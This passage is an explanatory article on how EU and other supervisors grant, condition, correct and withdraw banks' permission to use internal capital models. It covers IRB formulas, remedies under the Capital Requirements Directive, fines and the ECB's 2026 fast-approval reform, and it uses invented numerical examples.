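# Conditional approval, capital add-ons and withdrawal of permission for banks' internal risk models

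## What does permission to use an internal model give a bank?

An internal model permission, called accreditation in some countries, is a supervisor's approval for a bank to calculate its capital requirements with its own statistical model. A bank without one uses the standardised approach, in which the regulator sets the risk weights and formulas. The permission is valuable because a bank's own model usually produces a lower requirement for the same loans, so the bank can lend more for each euro of shareholders' money. If the model is weak, the supervisor can correct its results, restrict its use or, as a last resort, withdraw the permission.

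The rules are based on international standards that central banks and supervisors agree on in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy explain in *Understanding the banking sector capital framework in the European Union* that these standards have no legal force until a country or the EU writes them into law. The EU's version covered about 4,654 institutions in March 2026. Most of the smaller ones use the standardised approach, so mainly large banks use internal models. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in 21 of the 27 member states.

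### What capital is for

A bank funds its loans partly with debt, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which is mainly the money shareholders put in and the profits the bank kept. The bank has to repay depositors but not shareholders, so when borrowers default, the loss falls on capital first. A bank with 100 of loans, 95 of deposits and 5 of capital survives a loss of 4 but not a loss of 6.

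Banks left to themselves would probably hold too little capital. Dzezulskis and colleagues give two reasons why capital can cost a bank more than debt: tax systems treat the two differently, and lenders who expect a government rescue charge the bank less than its risk warrants. The bank's owners keep the savings from holding less capital, while depositors, other creditors and perhaps taxpayers bear part of the loss if the bank fails.

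The amount of capital a bank needs depends on what it owns. A government bond and a loan to a property developer can have the same face value but very different chances of default. Regulators therefore multiply each exposure by a risk weight and add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA). Capital requirements are a percentage of that total. The Basel minimum for total capital is 8%, before buffers and additions for particular banks.

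The highest-quality capital is Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), which consists of common shares, retained earnings and other reserves. The CET1 ratio is CET1 divided by RWA, and it is the figure investors and supervisors quote most often when they discuss a bank's strength. The ratio for euro area banks was 16% in late 2025, up from 12.7% a decade earlier, according to an ECB speech on the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) website.

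A bank can raise this ratio by finding more capital or by reporting fewer risk-weighted assets. An internal model works on the second.

### The same loans under two sets of rules

For example, a bank might have EUR 10 billion of mortgages (all numbers in this example are invented). Under the standardised approach, the loans have a risk weight of 35%, so risk-weighted assets (RWA) are EUR 3.5 billion and the capital requirement, at 8% of RWA, is EUR 280 million. If the bank's own model produces a risk weight of 15%, RWA fall to EUR 1.5 billion and the requirement falls to EUR 120 million. Permission to use the model therefore frees EUR 160 million of capital, which the bank can use for other lending or pay out to shareholders.

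Using the model also raises the bank's published CET1 ratio. If the bank has EUR 300 million of CET1, the ratio is 8.6% under the standard rules and 20% under the model, even though the borrowers and the houses are the same.

The 15% comes from the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, the method used for credit risk, which is the risk that borrowers do not repay. Its main inputs are the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within a year, and the loss given default (LGD), the share of the exposure that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. In the foundation version, the bank estimates only the PD and the regulator supplies the rest. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates the LGD and the amount that the borrower will owe at default, as BIS's *Overview of the revised credit risk framework* sets out.

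The bank does not pick the risk weight itself. It feeds its estimates into a formula that the regulator has fixed. For residential mortgages the Basel formula is:

K = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √0.15 × G(0.999)) / √0.85 ) − PD ]

risk weight = 12.5 × K

N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The N(...) term is the share of borrowers who would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. The 0.15 reflects how strongly borrowers tend to get into trouble together. The formula subtracts the PD because a bank should cover ordinary losses from its provisions and interest margin, and needs capital for losses beyond those. K is the capital required per euro of loans, and 12.5 is 1 divided by 8%.

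With a PD of 1% and an LGD of 12%, the bad-year default rate is 11%. Subtracting the PD leaves 10%, and multiplying that by the LGD gives a K of 1.2%. This K corresponds to a risk weight of 15% and a requirement of EUR 120 million on the EUR 10 billion book.

The requirement for the same loans depends heavily on the bank's estimates. If the bank puts the PD at 0.5% instead of 1%, the risk weight drops to 9.4% and the requirement to EUR 75 million. If it keeps the PD at 1% and halves its LGD estimate, the requirement halves to EUR 60 million.

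### Which models the final Basel III standards still allow

After the financial crisis of 2008–2009, the Basel Committee tightened its standards in two rounds. The second, agreed in 2017, dealt mostly with risk-weighted assets (RWA). The Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) cites studies that found RWA varied more between banks than differences in their portfolios could explain. The 2017 reform treated each kind of model differently.

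Banks may still use internal models for credit risk, with restrictions. Credit risk is the largest driver of banks' RWA, as the ECB noted in November 2025, so these models affect most of the capital at stake. Banks may use the advanced version of IRB for retail loans, such as mortgages, and for smaller companies. They may use only the foundation version for exposures to other banks and to companies in groups with revenues above EUR 500 million, and they may not use IRB at all for shareholdings.

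The middle restriction exists because large companies and banks rarely default. A single lender therefore has few observed losses from which to estimate an LGD, and different lenders' estimates diverged, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623* (2024). The same regulation, which put the final standards into EU law, introduced minimum values, or floors, for banks' own estimates. A bank must use the higher of its own figure and the floor. The BIS's Basel Framework, the Committee's consolidated rulebook, sets the PD floor at 0.05% for all borrowers except sovereigns.

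Market risk is the risk of losses on a trading book when prices move. Models for it have long used value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the trading loss that will be exceeded only on a stated small share of days. A one-day VaR of EUR 10 million at the 99% level means that losses are expected to exceed EUR 10 million on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times a year. VaR does not measure how much larger those losses would be. The new Basel rules still allow internal models for market risk but replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases.

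The EU has postponed that change. Banks there must stay with the older framework until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation delaying application date*. The ECB's (2026) guide to internal models, issued in June, therefore has two chapters on market risk, one for each generation of models. In the same month, the European Commission announced three years of relief from the new requirements, subject to scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council (*Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*). In October, Bautzer (2026) reported in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that the relief had done little to encourage banks in Europe to use internal models.

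Operational risk covers losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events, including fines for misconduct. Banks could once model this risk too, with permission. The Committee removed the option, reasoning that such losses are hard to predict with internal models and that capital had fallen short of the losses at some banks. Banks now use one standard formula, based on a measure of their income and, if the jurisdiction chooses, their past losses. The EU chose to leave past losses out.

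The Committee placed an output floor on the models that remain. A bank with permission must also calculate its RWA under the standardised approach, and its reported total may not be lower than 72.5% of that figure. If the floor applied to the mortgage book alone, it would be EUR 2.54 billion of RWA, or EUR 203 million of capital, and would cut the value of the permission from EUR 160 million to EUR 77 million.

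In practice the floor may have less effect than that. It applies to the bank's total, so a very low result for mortgages can count in full if the results for other portfolios are close to the standard figures. Regulators are also phasing it in, and Dzezulskis and colleagues expect only a limited average effect on EU banks through 2030, with differences between banks.

The leverage ratio is a separate backstop that uses no risk weights. It requires Tier 1 capital, which is CET1 plus certain perpetual instruments, of at least 3% of a bank's exposures. A bank with only the EUR 10 billion of mortgages would need EUR 300 million under this rule, more than under either risk-weighted calculation, so an internal model would not reduce the capital it needs. The permission reduces the capital a bank needs when its other assets have high enough risk weights to make the risk-weighted requirement the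 stricter one.

Countries differ in how much of this they have adopted. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the revised credit and operational risk standards and the output floor were in effect in about 80% of its member jurisdictions by October 2025. The United States has rejected the floor, as Wilkes (2026) noted in *Europe's next chore*. But under current US rules, models don't give the largest American banks the same advantage. These banks calculate their ratios both with models and with the standardised approach and must meet the stricter result, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* explains. In 2026 the US agencies proposed to drop the model-based calculation of credit and operational risk and keep a single, standardised one.

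### Why the permission is revocable

The first line of the Basel Framework's chapter on minimum requirements for the IRB approach says that a bank must meet them both to start using the approach and to keep using it. Permission is therefore a privilege in the sense that a bank has no claim to keep using a model that stops meeting the requirements. The word is slightly loose in the EU, where the law requires the ECB to grant permission to a bank that meets them.

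One reason to keep the permission open to review is that the bank gains when its model understates risk. In the mortgage example, estimating a single parameter at 0.5% instead of 1% frees EUR 45 million. A model can come to understate risk without anyone cheating, because its builders make many defensible choices, such as how many years of data to include, whether a past recession is still representative, and how to count a loan that defaulted and then recovered. If people inside the bank challenge the choices that lower the requirement less than those that raise it, the model's estimates will drift downwards. The Basel Committee wrote in 2017 that "incentives exist to minimise risk weights", and the EU's lawmakers cite a post-crisis analysis in which internal models tended to underestimate risk.

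The supervisor is also at a disadvantage in catching it, because the bank has the loan files and the staff who know which versions of the model they tried and discarded. The ECB expects the bank to document the model's development well enough for a qualified outsider to replicate it, and to keep a register of each model's key weaknesses. These records help, but the supervisor is still relying on what the bank writes about its own models.

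Sometimes nobody can settle the question from the data. Suppose a bank lends to 200 large companies. It should expect one default in ten years if their true annual PD is 0.05%, and two if it is 0.1%. A record of one default is consistent with either PD.

Regulators abolished internal models for operational risk, but the Basel Committee still holds that internal models should measure risk more accurately than standard weights do. This argument is reasonable, because a flat 35% risk weight requires the same capital for a doubtful mortgage as for a safe one of the same size, and so gives a bank a reason to choose the doubtful one at a higher interest rate. The revised standard weights distinguish between loans more finely than the old ones did, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Banks with IRB permission must also meet risk-management standards, which the European Parliament and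 Council did not want to discourage banks from adopting.

Withdrawal is also costly in the short run, because it would raise the capital requirement on the mortgage book from EUR 120 million to EUR 280 million, perhaps over a flaw that the bank could repair in a year. Supervisors therefore have milder remedies for a finding, which is a deficiency recorded in their inspection. They can impose several of these remedies as limitations, which restrict the model's use or correct its output until the bank has met linked obligations.

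The table lists the remedies from mildest to most severe and applies each to the mortgage book, ignoring the output floor and the leverage ratio. The sizes of the corrections are invented, and the order of the multiplier, floor and add-on depends on how large the supervisor makes them.

| Remedy | What the supervisor does | Capital for the mortgage book |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Orders the bank to correct a deficiency by a deadline while the permission continues | EUR 120 million |
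| Condition | Lets the permission take effect only once the bank meets a requirement | EUR 280 million, as before, until then |
| Multiplier | Increases the model's output by a factor, here 1.2 | EUR 144 million |
| Floor | Sets a minimum for a parameter or result, here an LGD of 16% | EUR 160 million |
| Capital add-on | Adds a fixed amount, here EUR 750 million of RWA | EUR 180 million |
| Partial use | Moves some portfolios to the standardised approach, here half the book | EUR 200 million |
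| Revocation | Withdraws the permission, in whole or for one type of risk | EUR 280 million |

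## What powers do supervisors have over a weak model, and in what order?

Supervisors in the EU don't have to try mild remedies before severe ones, so they can raise a model's output as soon as they find a serious flaw. The order matters mainly for withdrawal of permission. If a bank no longer meets the requirements for its model, the supervisor must let it show that the effect is immaterial or present a plan to fix the problem before withdrawing it.

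Most of these powers come from Article 101 of the Capital Requirements Directive, an EU law that each member state has to write into its own law.

### Article 101, step by step

The EU directive, in its January 2026 consolidated version, requires supervisors to review at least every three years whether a bank still meets the requirements for its models. They must look particularly at changes in the bank's business and at new products, because a model built on ordinary mortgages may work poorly for loans to landlords. They must also check that the bank's techniques are up to date, so a model can fail the review because its methods have become outdated.

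The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes detailed banking rules, compares how different banks' models treat similar risks, and supervisors must take its benchmarks into account when they assess a model. If one bank's loss given default (LGD) estimate is half that of its competitors on similar mortgages, the supervisor has a reason to ask why.

If the review finds a material deficiency in how the model captures risk, the supervisor must ensure that the bank corrects it or take steps to limit the consequences. The directive lists higher multipliers, capital add-ons and "other appropriate and effective measures", which leaves the list open.

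A different procedure applies when the bank no longer meets the legal requirements for using the model. Suppose the bank with the EUR 10 billion mortgage book left out some defaulted loans that the rules required it to include in the data for its LGD estimate. The supervisor must require the bank either to demonstrate that the effect is immaterial, where the EU's capital regulation allows that defence, or to present a plan with a deadline for returning to compliance. If the plan is unlikely to achieve full compliance, or the deadline is inappropriate, the supervisor must demand a better plan.

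If the bank is unlikely to comply by an appropriate deadline and hasn't shown that the effect is immaterial, the permission "shall be revoked or limited". A limited permission covers the areas that comply and those that can comply in time, so the bank may keep using its model on a portfolio where it doesn't yet comply. If the missing loans were all in one country, for instance, the bank might lose permission for that country's mortgages and keep it for mortgages elsewhere.

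A supervisor can require a repair plan and impose a capital multiplier at the same time, and often should. A plan might take eighteen months to fix the mortgage model, and the bank would hold too little capital in the meantime. A multiplier raises the capital requirement immediately, and the supervisor can remove it once the model is fixed.

The EU has softened a further rule for market risk models. Under the version of the directive consolidated in December 2024 (European Union, 2024), if numerous overshootings (days when the trading loss exceeds the VaR estimate) showed that a model was not accurate enough, the supervisor had to revoke the permission or make sure that the bank improved the model promptly. Under the 2024 amending directive, published by the Council of the EU, supervisors must instead "review the conditions for the permission" or require the improvement.

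The amendment also changed the evidence supervisors use, which now comes from two tests of individual trading desks. Back-testing compares the model's loss estimates with actual results. The profit and loss attribution test checks whether the risk model's gains and losses match those calculated by the bank's own pricing systems. The new wording comes slightly before the change in practice, since banks in the EU don't move to the new market risk rules until 2027.

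Supervisors have lost an explicit instruction to consider revoking permission when a model keeps failing its tests. This probably matters less than it seems. The old text never required them to revoke permission, because prompt improvement was always the alternative, and the general procedure for non-compliance still covers market risk models.

### The bank's duty to report its own failure

Three years is a long time to leave a faulty model alone, and the bank will usually know about the fault first, so Article 146 of the Capital Requirements Regulation also puts a duty on the bank. Under the 2013 wording, a bank that stops meeting the IRB requirements must notify the supervisor. It must then either present a satisfactory plan and carry it out within an agreed period, or show that the effect is immaterial.

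The article contains no penalty and no mention of revocation. If the plan fails, the supervisor has to go back to the directive.

The duty to report non-compliance is useful, but a bank has a financial reason to report late. If the correct requirement for the mortgage book is EUR 150 million and the faulty model produces EUR 120 million, the bank has EUR 30 million of capital free for other uses for as long as it doesn't report the flaw. The bank can also sincerely convince itself that a flaw is too small to count as non-compliance. The duty works best when the supervisor would have a fair chance of finding the flaw anyway.

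### When extra capital becomes compulsory

Under Article 101, the supervisor can choose between a multiplier, an add-on and another measure. But under Article 104a, it must impose an additional capital requirement if its evaluation shows that a bank's non-compliance will probably leave the bank's capital requirement too low.

An add-on to the model's RWA changes the figure from which the bank calculates its ordinary requirement. The additional requirement under Article 104a is a separate instrument that comes on top of the ordinary requirement and applies to the whole institution.

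A bank can face this requirement without breaking any rule, because the directive also covers risks that the ordinary calculation is likely to underestimate "despite compliance with the applicable requirements". This is reasonable, since a bank can follow every instruction for estimating a probability of default and still get it wrong if the past ten years were unusually good.

The requirement equals the capital that the supervisor considers adequate minus the capital that the rules already require. If the supervisor considers EUR 150 million adequate and the rules already require EUR 120 million, the requirement is EUR 30 million. At least three quarters of that, EUR 22.5 million, must be Tier 1 capital, and at least three quarters of the Tier 1 part, about EUR 16.9 million, must be CET1. The supervisor can insist on a higher share. The bank may not count the same capital towards its minimum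 requirement or its buffers.

The output floor and the additional requirement can both compensate for the same weak model. Suppose a bank has EUR 100 billion of RWA and an additional requirement of 2%, or EUR 2 billion. If the floor raises its RWA to EUR 110 billion, the same 2% becomes EUR 2.2 billion, although nothing about the bank has changed. The 2024 amendments hold the amount at EUR 2 billion until the supervisor has reviewed it. The supervisor must then remove any part that covers risks the floor already covers in full.

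Article 104 adds powers over the bank's wider business, not only its model. The supervisor can restrict the bank's activities, limit its dividends and bonuses, order it to keep its profits as capital, or require more frequent reports. Article 102 requires the supervisor to act before a breach if there is evidence that the bank is likely to break the rules within the next twelve months. These powers help when a bank would struggle to meet its capital requirement without the model, since the supervisor can make it build up capital before restricting its permission to use the model.

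### How much the law leaves to the supervisor

Much of this law is mandatory in form, but in most cases the duty depends on a judgement that the supervisor makes itself.

| Situation | What the supervisor must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Material deficiency in how the model captures risk | Get it corrected or limit the consequences | What is material, which measure to use and how large to make it |
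| Tests show that a trading desk's model is no longer accurate enough | Review the conditions for the permission or require prompt improvement | Which of the two |
| The bank no longer meets the requirements | Demand a plan with a deadline or proof that the effect is immaterial | Whether the plan or the proof is good enough |
| Non-compliance will probably leave capital too low | Impose an additional requirement | How much capital is adequate |
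| The bank is unlikely to comply in time and has not proved immateriality | Revoke or limit the permission | What is unlikely, how long is appropriate, and whether to revoke or limit |

Article 101 does not specify a probability for "unlikely", a number of months for "appropriate deadline", or a limit on how many plans a bank may submit. A bank could therefore stay out of compliance for years, as long as the supervisor keeps concluding that the latest plan will probably work.

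Some of this latitude is justified. A bank that has to rebuild an LGD model needs to collect data on old defaults, develop the model, have its own staff check it and then get the supervisor's approval. A fixed one-year limit would punish banks for the difficulty of the repair and might encourage them to choose a quick fix over a sound one. But the latitude also helps a supervisor who just wants to avoid a confrontation. I expect the duty to revoke or limit permission to constrain supervisors mainly in extreme cases, such as when a bank has no credible plan or has missed several deadlines.

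The European Central Bank's *Delegation of the power to adopt decisions on internal models* (2021) allows heads of unit to extend a deadline set in an earlier supervisory decision. The supervised bank must ask at least 30 days before the deadline expires. The extension may not be longer than the original period or twelve months, whichever is shorter.

A head of unit cannot grant a second extension of the same deadline. They also cannot grant any extension to a bank with the worst governance score, 4, or to a bank whose CET1 ratio is less than one percentage point above the level the ECB has asked it to hold. These requests go to the ECB's Supervisory Board and its Governing Council, which can still agree to them. A head of unit also cannot refuse a request, so refusals go to the same two bodies.

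That arrangement makes repeated delay more visible to senior people, which should discourage it. But it also makes a first extension easier to grant than to refuse, though the head of unit must still consider whether the extension is reasonable and whether it would undermine the original measure.

### Rules outside EU banking

The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2024), grants IRB permission to banks that are "materially compliant" with its requirements, so a small defect need not stop an application. It makes banks responsible for ensuring that their models are compliant and suitably conservative.

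Jersey's supervisor, the Jersey Financial Services Commission (JFSC), uses a similar test. Its *Credit risk* (2026) defines a bank as materially compliant if the effect of any non-compliance is immaterial both for each rating system and overall. A rating system is the model together with the data, processes and controls around it.

The test for each system matters because large banks can easily hide a bad model in a big total. If a flaw understates the mortgage book's RWA of EUR 1.5 billion by 10%, the EUR 150 million error is only 0.15% of the total at a bank with RWA of EUR 100 billion.

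The overall test adds little when the effect is measured as a percentage of RWA, because if every system understates its RWA by less than 2%, the total is also understated by less than 2%. The test matters if the supervisor measures the effect in money or against the bank's spare capital, since many small errors can then add up to a serious shortfall.

Jersey's supervisor, the JFSC, can also approve a material change that reduces a model's non-compliance without eliminating it, so a bank can fix a model with several defects in stages. If the JFSC could approve only changes that left the model materially compliant, it would have to reject partial repairs and leave the worse version in use. The change must not move any exposures to a more sophisticated approach, which prevents the bank from using a repair to extend its modelling to new areas.

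On paper, the rules on non-compliant internal models are stricter for EU banks than for Irish insurers. Under the text in Better Regulation's *Regulation 130 Non-compliance* (2016), an insurer whose internal model no longer complies must present a plan without delay or show that the effect is immaterial. If it fails to carry out the plan, the Central Bank of Ireland *may* make it return to the standard calculation. An EU bank supervisor *must* revoke or limit the permission once timely compliance becomes unlikely, even if the plan has not yet failed. However, a supervisor reluctant to revoke permission can be about as lenient by judging the plan optimistically.

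Withdrawal would be a weak threat in the United States. The largest banks must meet the standardised requirement whether or not they use a model, so losing the model would either leave their capital requirement unchanged or lower it. A US supervisor who thinks a model understates risk therefore has more reason to correct its output than to stop its use. The US agencies' 2026 proposal would make this issue largely irrelevant.

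### What a bank can do about a decision

EU law gives a bank the right to comment before an authority takes a decision against it, and the bank can challenge an ECB decision in the EU courts. If the supervisor imposes an additional capital requirement, it must justify it in writing, with a clear account of its full assessment. A bank can hardly contest an estimate of adequate capital without knowing how the supervisor arrived at it.

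A bank can also request an internal review, in which the ECB's Administrative Board of Review gives an opinion on the decision. According to the same 2021 ECB decision, the Supervisory Board should take this opinion into account and send a new draft to the Governing Council. The opinion is not binding, but the ECB has to decide again.

The bank's best argument against full revocation is probably proportionality, the principle that an authority should go no further than it needs to. The directive explicitly allows a supervisor to limit the permission instead. If the fault affects only one portfolio, the bank can argue that it should keep the model for the others. This argument is weaker if the fault lies in something all the models share, such as the bank's data or internal checks.

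International groups have several supervisors, who may disagree. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/99* (2016) required the group's lead supervisor and the other supervisors concerned to work towards a joint decision on revocation, add-ons or restrictions. For revocation, the decision belonged to the lead supervisor and the supervisors of subsidiaries that used the model and were affected by its weaknesses. The EU has since revised its rules on cooperation between supervisors, and A&O Shearman's *Implementing Regulation updating ITS on joint decision process for internal models authorisation* describes matching changes to the procedure for granting permissions. Joint decisions stop one country from withdrawing permission for a shared model without regard to the others, but they require more supervisors to agree before any of them can act.

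### Remedies and fines

A multiplier or an add-on is a remedy that brings the bank's capital figure closer to what the supervisor thinks is right. The bank need not be at fault, and the supervisor should lift the measure once the model is sound. A fine punishes a breach and doesn't make the capital figure more accurate. To set one, the authority considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how far the bank was responsible, whether it cooperated and whether it had done the same thing before.

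The amending directive from the Council of the EU lists the breaches for which authorities must be able to impose penalties. Several apply directly to internal models:

- using a model without the necessary permission
- obtaining the permission through false statements
- breaking the conditions of the permission
- giving the supervisor incomplete or inaccurate information in certain required reports
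- repeatedly failing to comply with a supervisory decision

The list also includes failure to meet the requirements for calculating risk-weighted assets (RWA). This makes the boundary somewhat less clear, because an honest mistake in a model can also fall under this heading. The bank's degree of responsibility would then affect whether it should be fined and how much.

Fines can reach 10% of a bank's annual net turnover, or twice the profit from the breach. If the breach continues, the authority can also charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day, for up to six months, and member states may set a higher daily maximum. Individuals responsible for the breach can be fined up to EUR 5 million and temporarily banned. The authority can also withdraw the bank's authorisation (its licence to operate as a bank), which is far more drastic than withdrawing permission for a model.

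For a bank with an annual turnover of EUR 3.65 billion, the maximum fine based on turnover would be EUR 365 million. The daily payments could reach EUR 500,000 a day, or roughly EUR 90 million over six months. The gain from a single weak model may be much smaller. If the bank avoids holding EUR 30 million of capital, and capital costs it six percentage points a year more than debt, it saves EUR 1.8 million a year. Even a fine far below the maximum could therefore wipe out the benefit of hiding the flaw, if the supervisor finds the flaw and is willing to impose a fine.

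## How does a supervisor approve a model with conditions?

A supervisor that finds defects in a bank's model can still approve it with binding conditions, which may postpone the model's use, restrict it or set a deadline for repairs. Until recently, the ECB normally investigated a new or materially changed model on site before the bank could use it. Since 1 October 2026, banks under its supervision can start using many revised credit risk models before any investigation, if their own control staff confirm that the models comply. Until the ECB investigates, it limits the reduction in risk weights to 2%.

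### From application to decision

The bank checks the model first. One team builds it, a separate validation unit tests it, and internal audit reviews the work. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Model approval* (2022) lists documents from all three among the minimum contents of an IRB application. The bank must also describe its IT systems and controls, confirm that its decision-making bodies have approved the model, and assess the model against the EU's capital regulation and the ECB's guide to internal models. For a market risk model, it must add the back-testing record and sample reports showing that it uses the model in its business.

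The bank must state in its self-assessments whether it meets the requirements. If it claims compliance and inspectors find otherwise, the supervisor learns about the bank's controls as well as its model.

According to the ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018), the ECB usually invites a bank to send in a set of standard templates before it applies, then tells the bank whether it looks ready. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) introduced a similar check in January 2026. A bank can now agree a submission slot in advance, and the PRA takes four weeks to check whether the application is complete and good enough, according to an article published by the trade body UK Finance. The PRA can pause the four weeks if the bank is slow to answer questions.

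The ECB then appoints a head of mission to lead the on-site investigation. This person can't come from the team that supervises the bank day to day, although its members may take part. The bank gets at least five working days' notice, and usually a few weeks.

The inspectors interview staff, follow a process from start to finish to see whether the bank applies it, and recalculate figures from the bank's data. They also sample individual loans and ask the bank to run the model under past or hypothetical market conditions. For a mortgage model, they might take a hundred defaulted loans and check whether the recorded losses include the cost of selling the houses.

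Supervisors grade each finding from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high impact), based on its actual or potential effect on the bank's finances, capital requirements, governance or risk control. A finding can therefore be severe even if it has not yet changed the capital figure, for example if the validation unit reports to the people who build the models.

The bank sees the draft report, discusses it at an exit meeting and has two weeks to comment in writing. The ECB's internal models specialists, not the head of mission, then draft the decision, and the day-to-day supervisors review it. Once the Supervisory Board has accepted the draft, the bank normally has another two weeks to comment. The final version is adopted unless the Governing Council objects, and it binds the bank immediately. The bank must then send a plan for the required repairs, and the day-to-day supervisors monitor its progress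 until they are satisfied.

The ECB is revising its guide to clarify some of these processes and expects to publish the new text by the end of 2026.

### Four kinds of attached term

The Irish central bank describes the possible outcomes as approval, conditional approval and rejection. "Conditional" is imprecise here, because the ECB can attach four kinds of term to a decision and calls only one of them a condition.

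| Term | What it does | If the bank doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Suspends the permission until the bank has taken a specified action | The permission doesn't take effect, and a bank that uses the model anyway does so without permission |
| Limitation | Restricts the use of the model or corrects its parameters or results, from the day the permission takes effect | The ECB may reconsider the permission and revoke it in whole or in part |
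| Obligation | Requires a specified action by a deadline, while the bank uses the model without restriction | The ECB may reconsider the permission and revoke it in whole or in part |
| Recommendation | Suggests an improvement, with no binding deadline | No direct legal consequence |

A single decision can combine them. Suppose the bank with EUR 10 billion of mortgages wants to introduce a new model that estimates LGD at 12%. The inspectors find that the bank's reporting system can't yet process the new estimates, that the data omit defaulted loans from one region, and that some documentation is hard to follow.

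The ECB could make the reporting system a condition, so that the bank keeps its old calculation until the system works. It could oblige the bank to add the missing loans within 15 months and, as a limitation, require an LGD of at least 16% in the meantime. The limitation would raise the capital requirement under the new model from EUR 120 million to EUR 160 million. The ECB could also recommend clearer documentation.

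According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), a limitation with linked obligations applies until the ECB confirms in writing that the bank has fulfilled them. The bank would therefore hold an extra EUR 40 million of capital until the ECB confirmed that it had added the loans, even if the bank had announced this earlier. This gives the bank a reason to add them quickly.

An obligation alone creates no such pressure before its deadline, which can be distant. In the ECB's review of models at 65 banks, more than 40% of obligations ran for 12 to 18 months and about a third ran longer. Obligations alone therefore suit defects that have little effect on capital. When the ECB found that a defect made the capital requirement too low, it acted at once, for example by imposing a limitation, and 74% of the review's decisions contained at least one limitation.

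Conditions cause a problem when the new model would raise the capital requirement. If the old model gives a requirement of EUR 120 million and the new one EUR 150 million, a condition keeps the lower requirement in force while the bank repairs its reporting system. The supervisor would usually do better to let the new model take effect and attach an obligation.

The ECB expects banks to record restrictions, such as conditions, in their registers of internal models. This record is useful because a bank may have dozens of models, and the staff who calculate capital each quarter are often not the people who negotiated the permission, so they may not otherwise know which conditions apply.

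The PRA also supervises insurers, and since the end of 2024 it has been able to approve an insurer's internal model with a known limitation and impose a capital add-on to cover it. When the ECB imposes a limitation on a bank's model, it usually also orders the bank to repair the defect, whereas the insurer's add-on can stay in place for as long as the flaw does. This is sensible if the data needed for a repair don't exist, or if the repair would cost more than it is worth. But the regulator has to be able to estimate the size of the flaw, and an insurer has little reason to improve the model if the add-on is cheaper than the repair.

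### The parallel run

An older safeguard is the parallel run, in which a bank calculates its capital requirement by both the old and the new method for a time, but only the old result counts. In the United States, the advanced approaches, which are the model-based rules for the largest banks, require a satisfactory parallel run of at least four consecutive quarters before the supervisor allows the model's results to count.

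Running the model in parallel with the standard rules is a good test of whether the bank can operate it. Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets under the standard rules stay near USD 500 billion for a year, while the model produces USD 430, 425, 520 and 428 billion in successive quarters. The third figure might come from a data error, and the supervisor can ask about it before it affects the bank's official capital ratio.

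A parallel run is much worse at testing whether the estimates are right. If ten years of records are too few to estimate the default probability of 200 large companies reliably, four quarters without a default provide almost no evidence about it. Those four quarters are also unlikely to include a recession.

Banks in the euro area have run models in parallel mainly because they were waiting for approval. Zawya's *ECB to speed up approval of banks capital risk model changes* reports that the previous process could force them to maintain both the old and new models for long periods. The consultancy ADVISORI's *Less & Faster IRB Model Changes* puts the usual delay at 12 to 18 months, though this is best treated as a rough estimate from a firm that sells advice.

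UK banks complain of similar waits. In the survey that UK Finance published, 78% of respondents said approval of an IRB model took more than 18 months, and a third had waited more than two years for feedback from the regulator. The sample was small, and its author works for a firm that advises banks on models. Still, the regulators agree that approval has been too slow.

Delay can also make the bank less safe. If the new model is better than the old one, the bank keeps using the worse model while it waits. If the old model understates risk, the bank also holds too little capital unless the supervisor has already imposed a correction.

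### The ECB's reform of 2026

The ECB (2026) announced on 30 March that it would move most of its scrutiny of credit risk model changes from before their introduction to after it. The new process began on 1 October and works as follows:

1. The bank submits a complete application for a material change to a model, or for a material extension of the model to new exposures.
2. The bank's internal control function confirms that the revised model complies with the rules and that the bank is ready to use it. The ECB has to find this confirmation credible.
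3. The ECB grants permission quickly and imposes a floor. For a change, the floor is 98% of the current risk weights. For an extension, it is 100%.
4. The bank uses the new model. The ECB lifts the floor only after a targeted on-site investigation.

Suppose a bank has a portfolio with RWA of EUR 50 billion, and a revised model would cut this to EUR 42 billion. The bank can use the model right away, but the floor is 98% of EUR 50 billion, so it must count EUR 49 billion. At the 8% minimum, its capital requirement falls from EUR 4 billion to EUR 3.92 billion, a saving of EUR 80 million. If the investigation supports the model and the ECB lifts the floor, the requirement falls to EUR 3.36 billion and the saving grows by EUR 560 million to EUR 640 million.

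If the revised model produced EUR 55 billion instead, the bank would count the full EUR 55 billion, because the floor only limits reductions.

An extension brings no capital saving until the investigation. For instance, a bank that extends a model to newly acquired loans can manage them with the same ratings as its other loans but can't apply lower risk weights to them. The stricter floor is reasonable because a model that works for one group of borrowers may fail for another.

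In "sensitive cases", the ECB can still make a bank wait for the outcome of an investigation. KPMG's *IRB model changes* notes that the ECB has not clearly defined these cases, which gives its supervisors discretion, especially over banks whose control functions have performed badly before. KPMG also warns that a later investigation could produce serious findings and even force a bank to reverse a change. Fast approval is therefore provisional in practice, and a bank that rushes a change may have to redo it.

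The ECB's main reason for the reform is that banks' applications have largely determined where it sends its inspectors. Applications triggered more than 90% of its 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025. A bank that left a poor model unchanged was less likely to be inspected than one that tried to improve its model, which is close to the opposite of what a supervisor should want. The ECB now plans to choose more of its own targets, such as models whose results differ sharply from those of other banks.

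The process has applied only since 1 October 2026, so nobody yet knows how often investigations will contradict what banks have certified. The ECB also set no deadline for each investigation in its announcement.

### Which changes need approval at all

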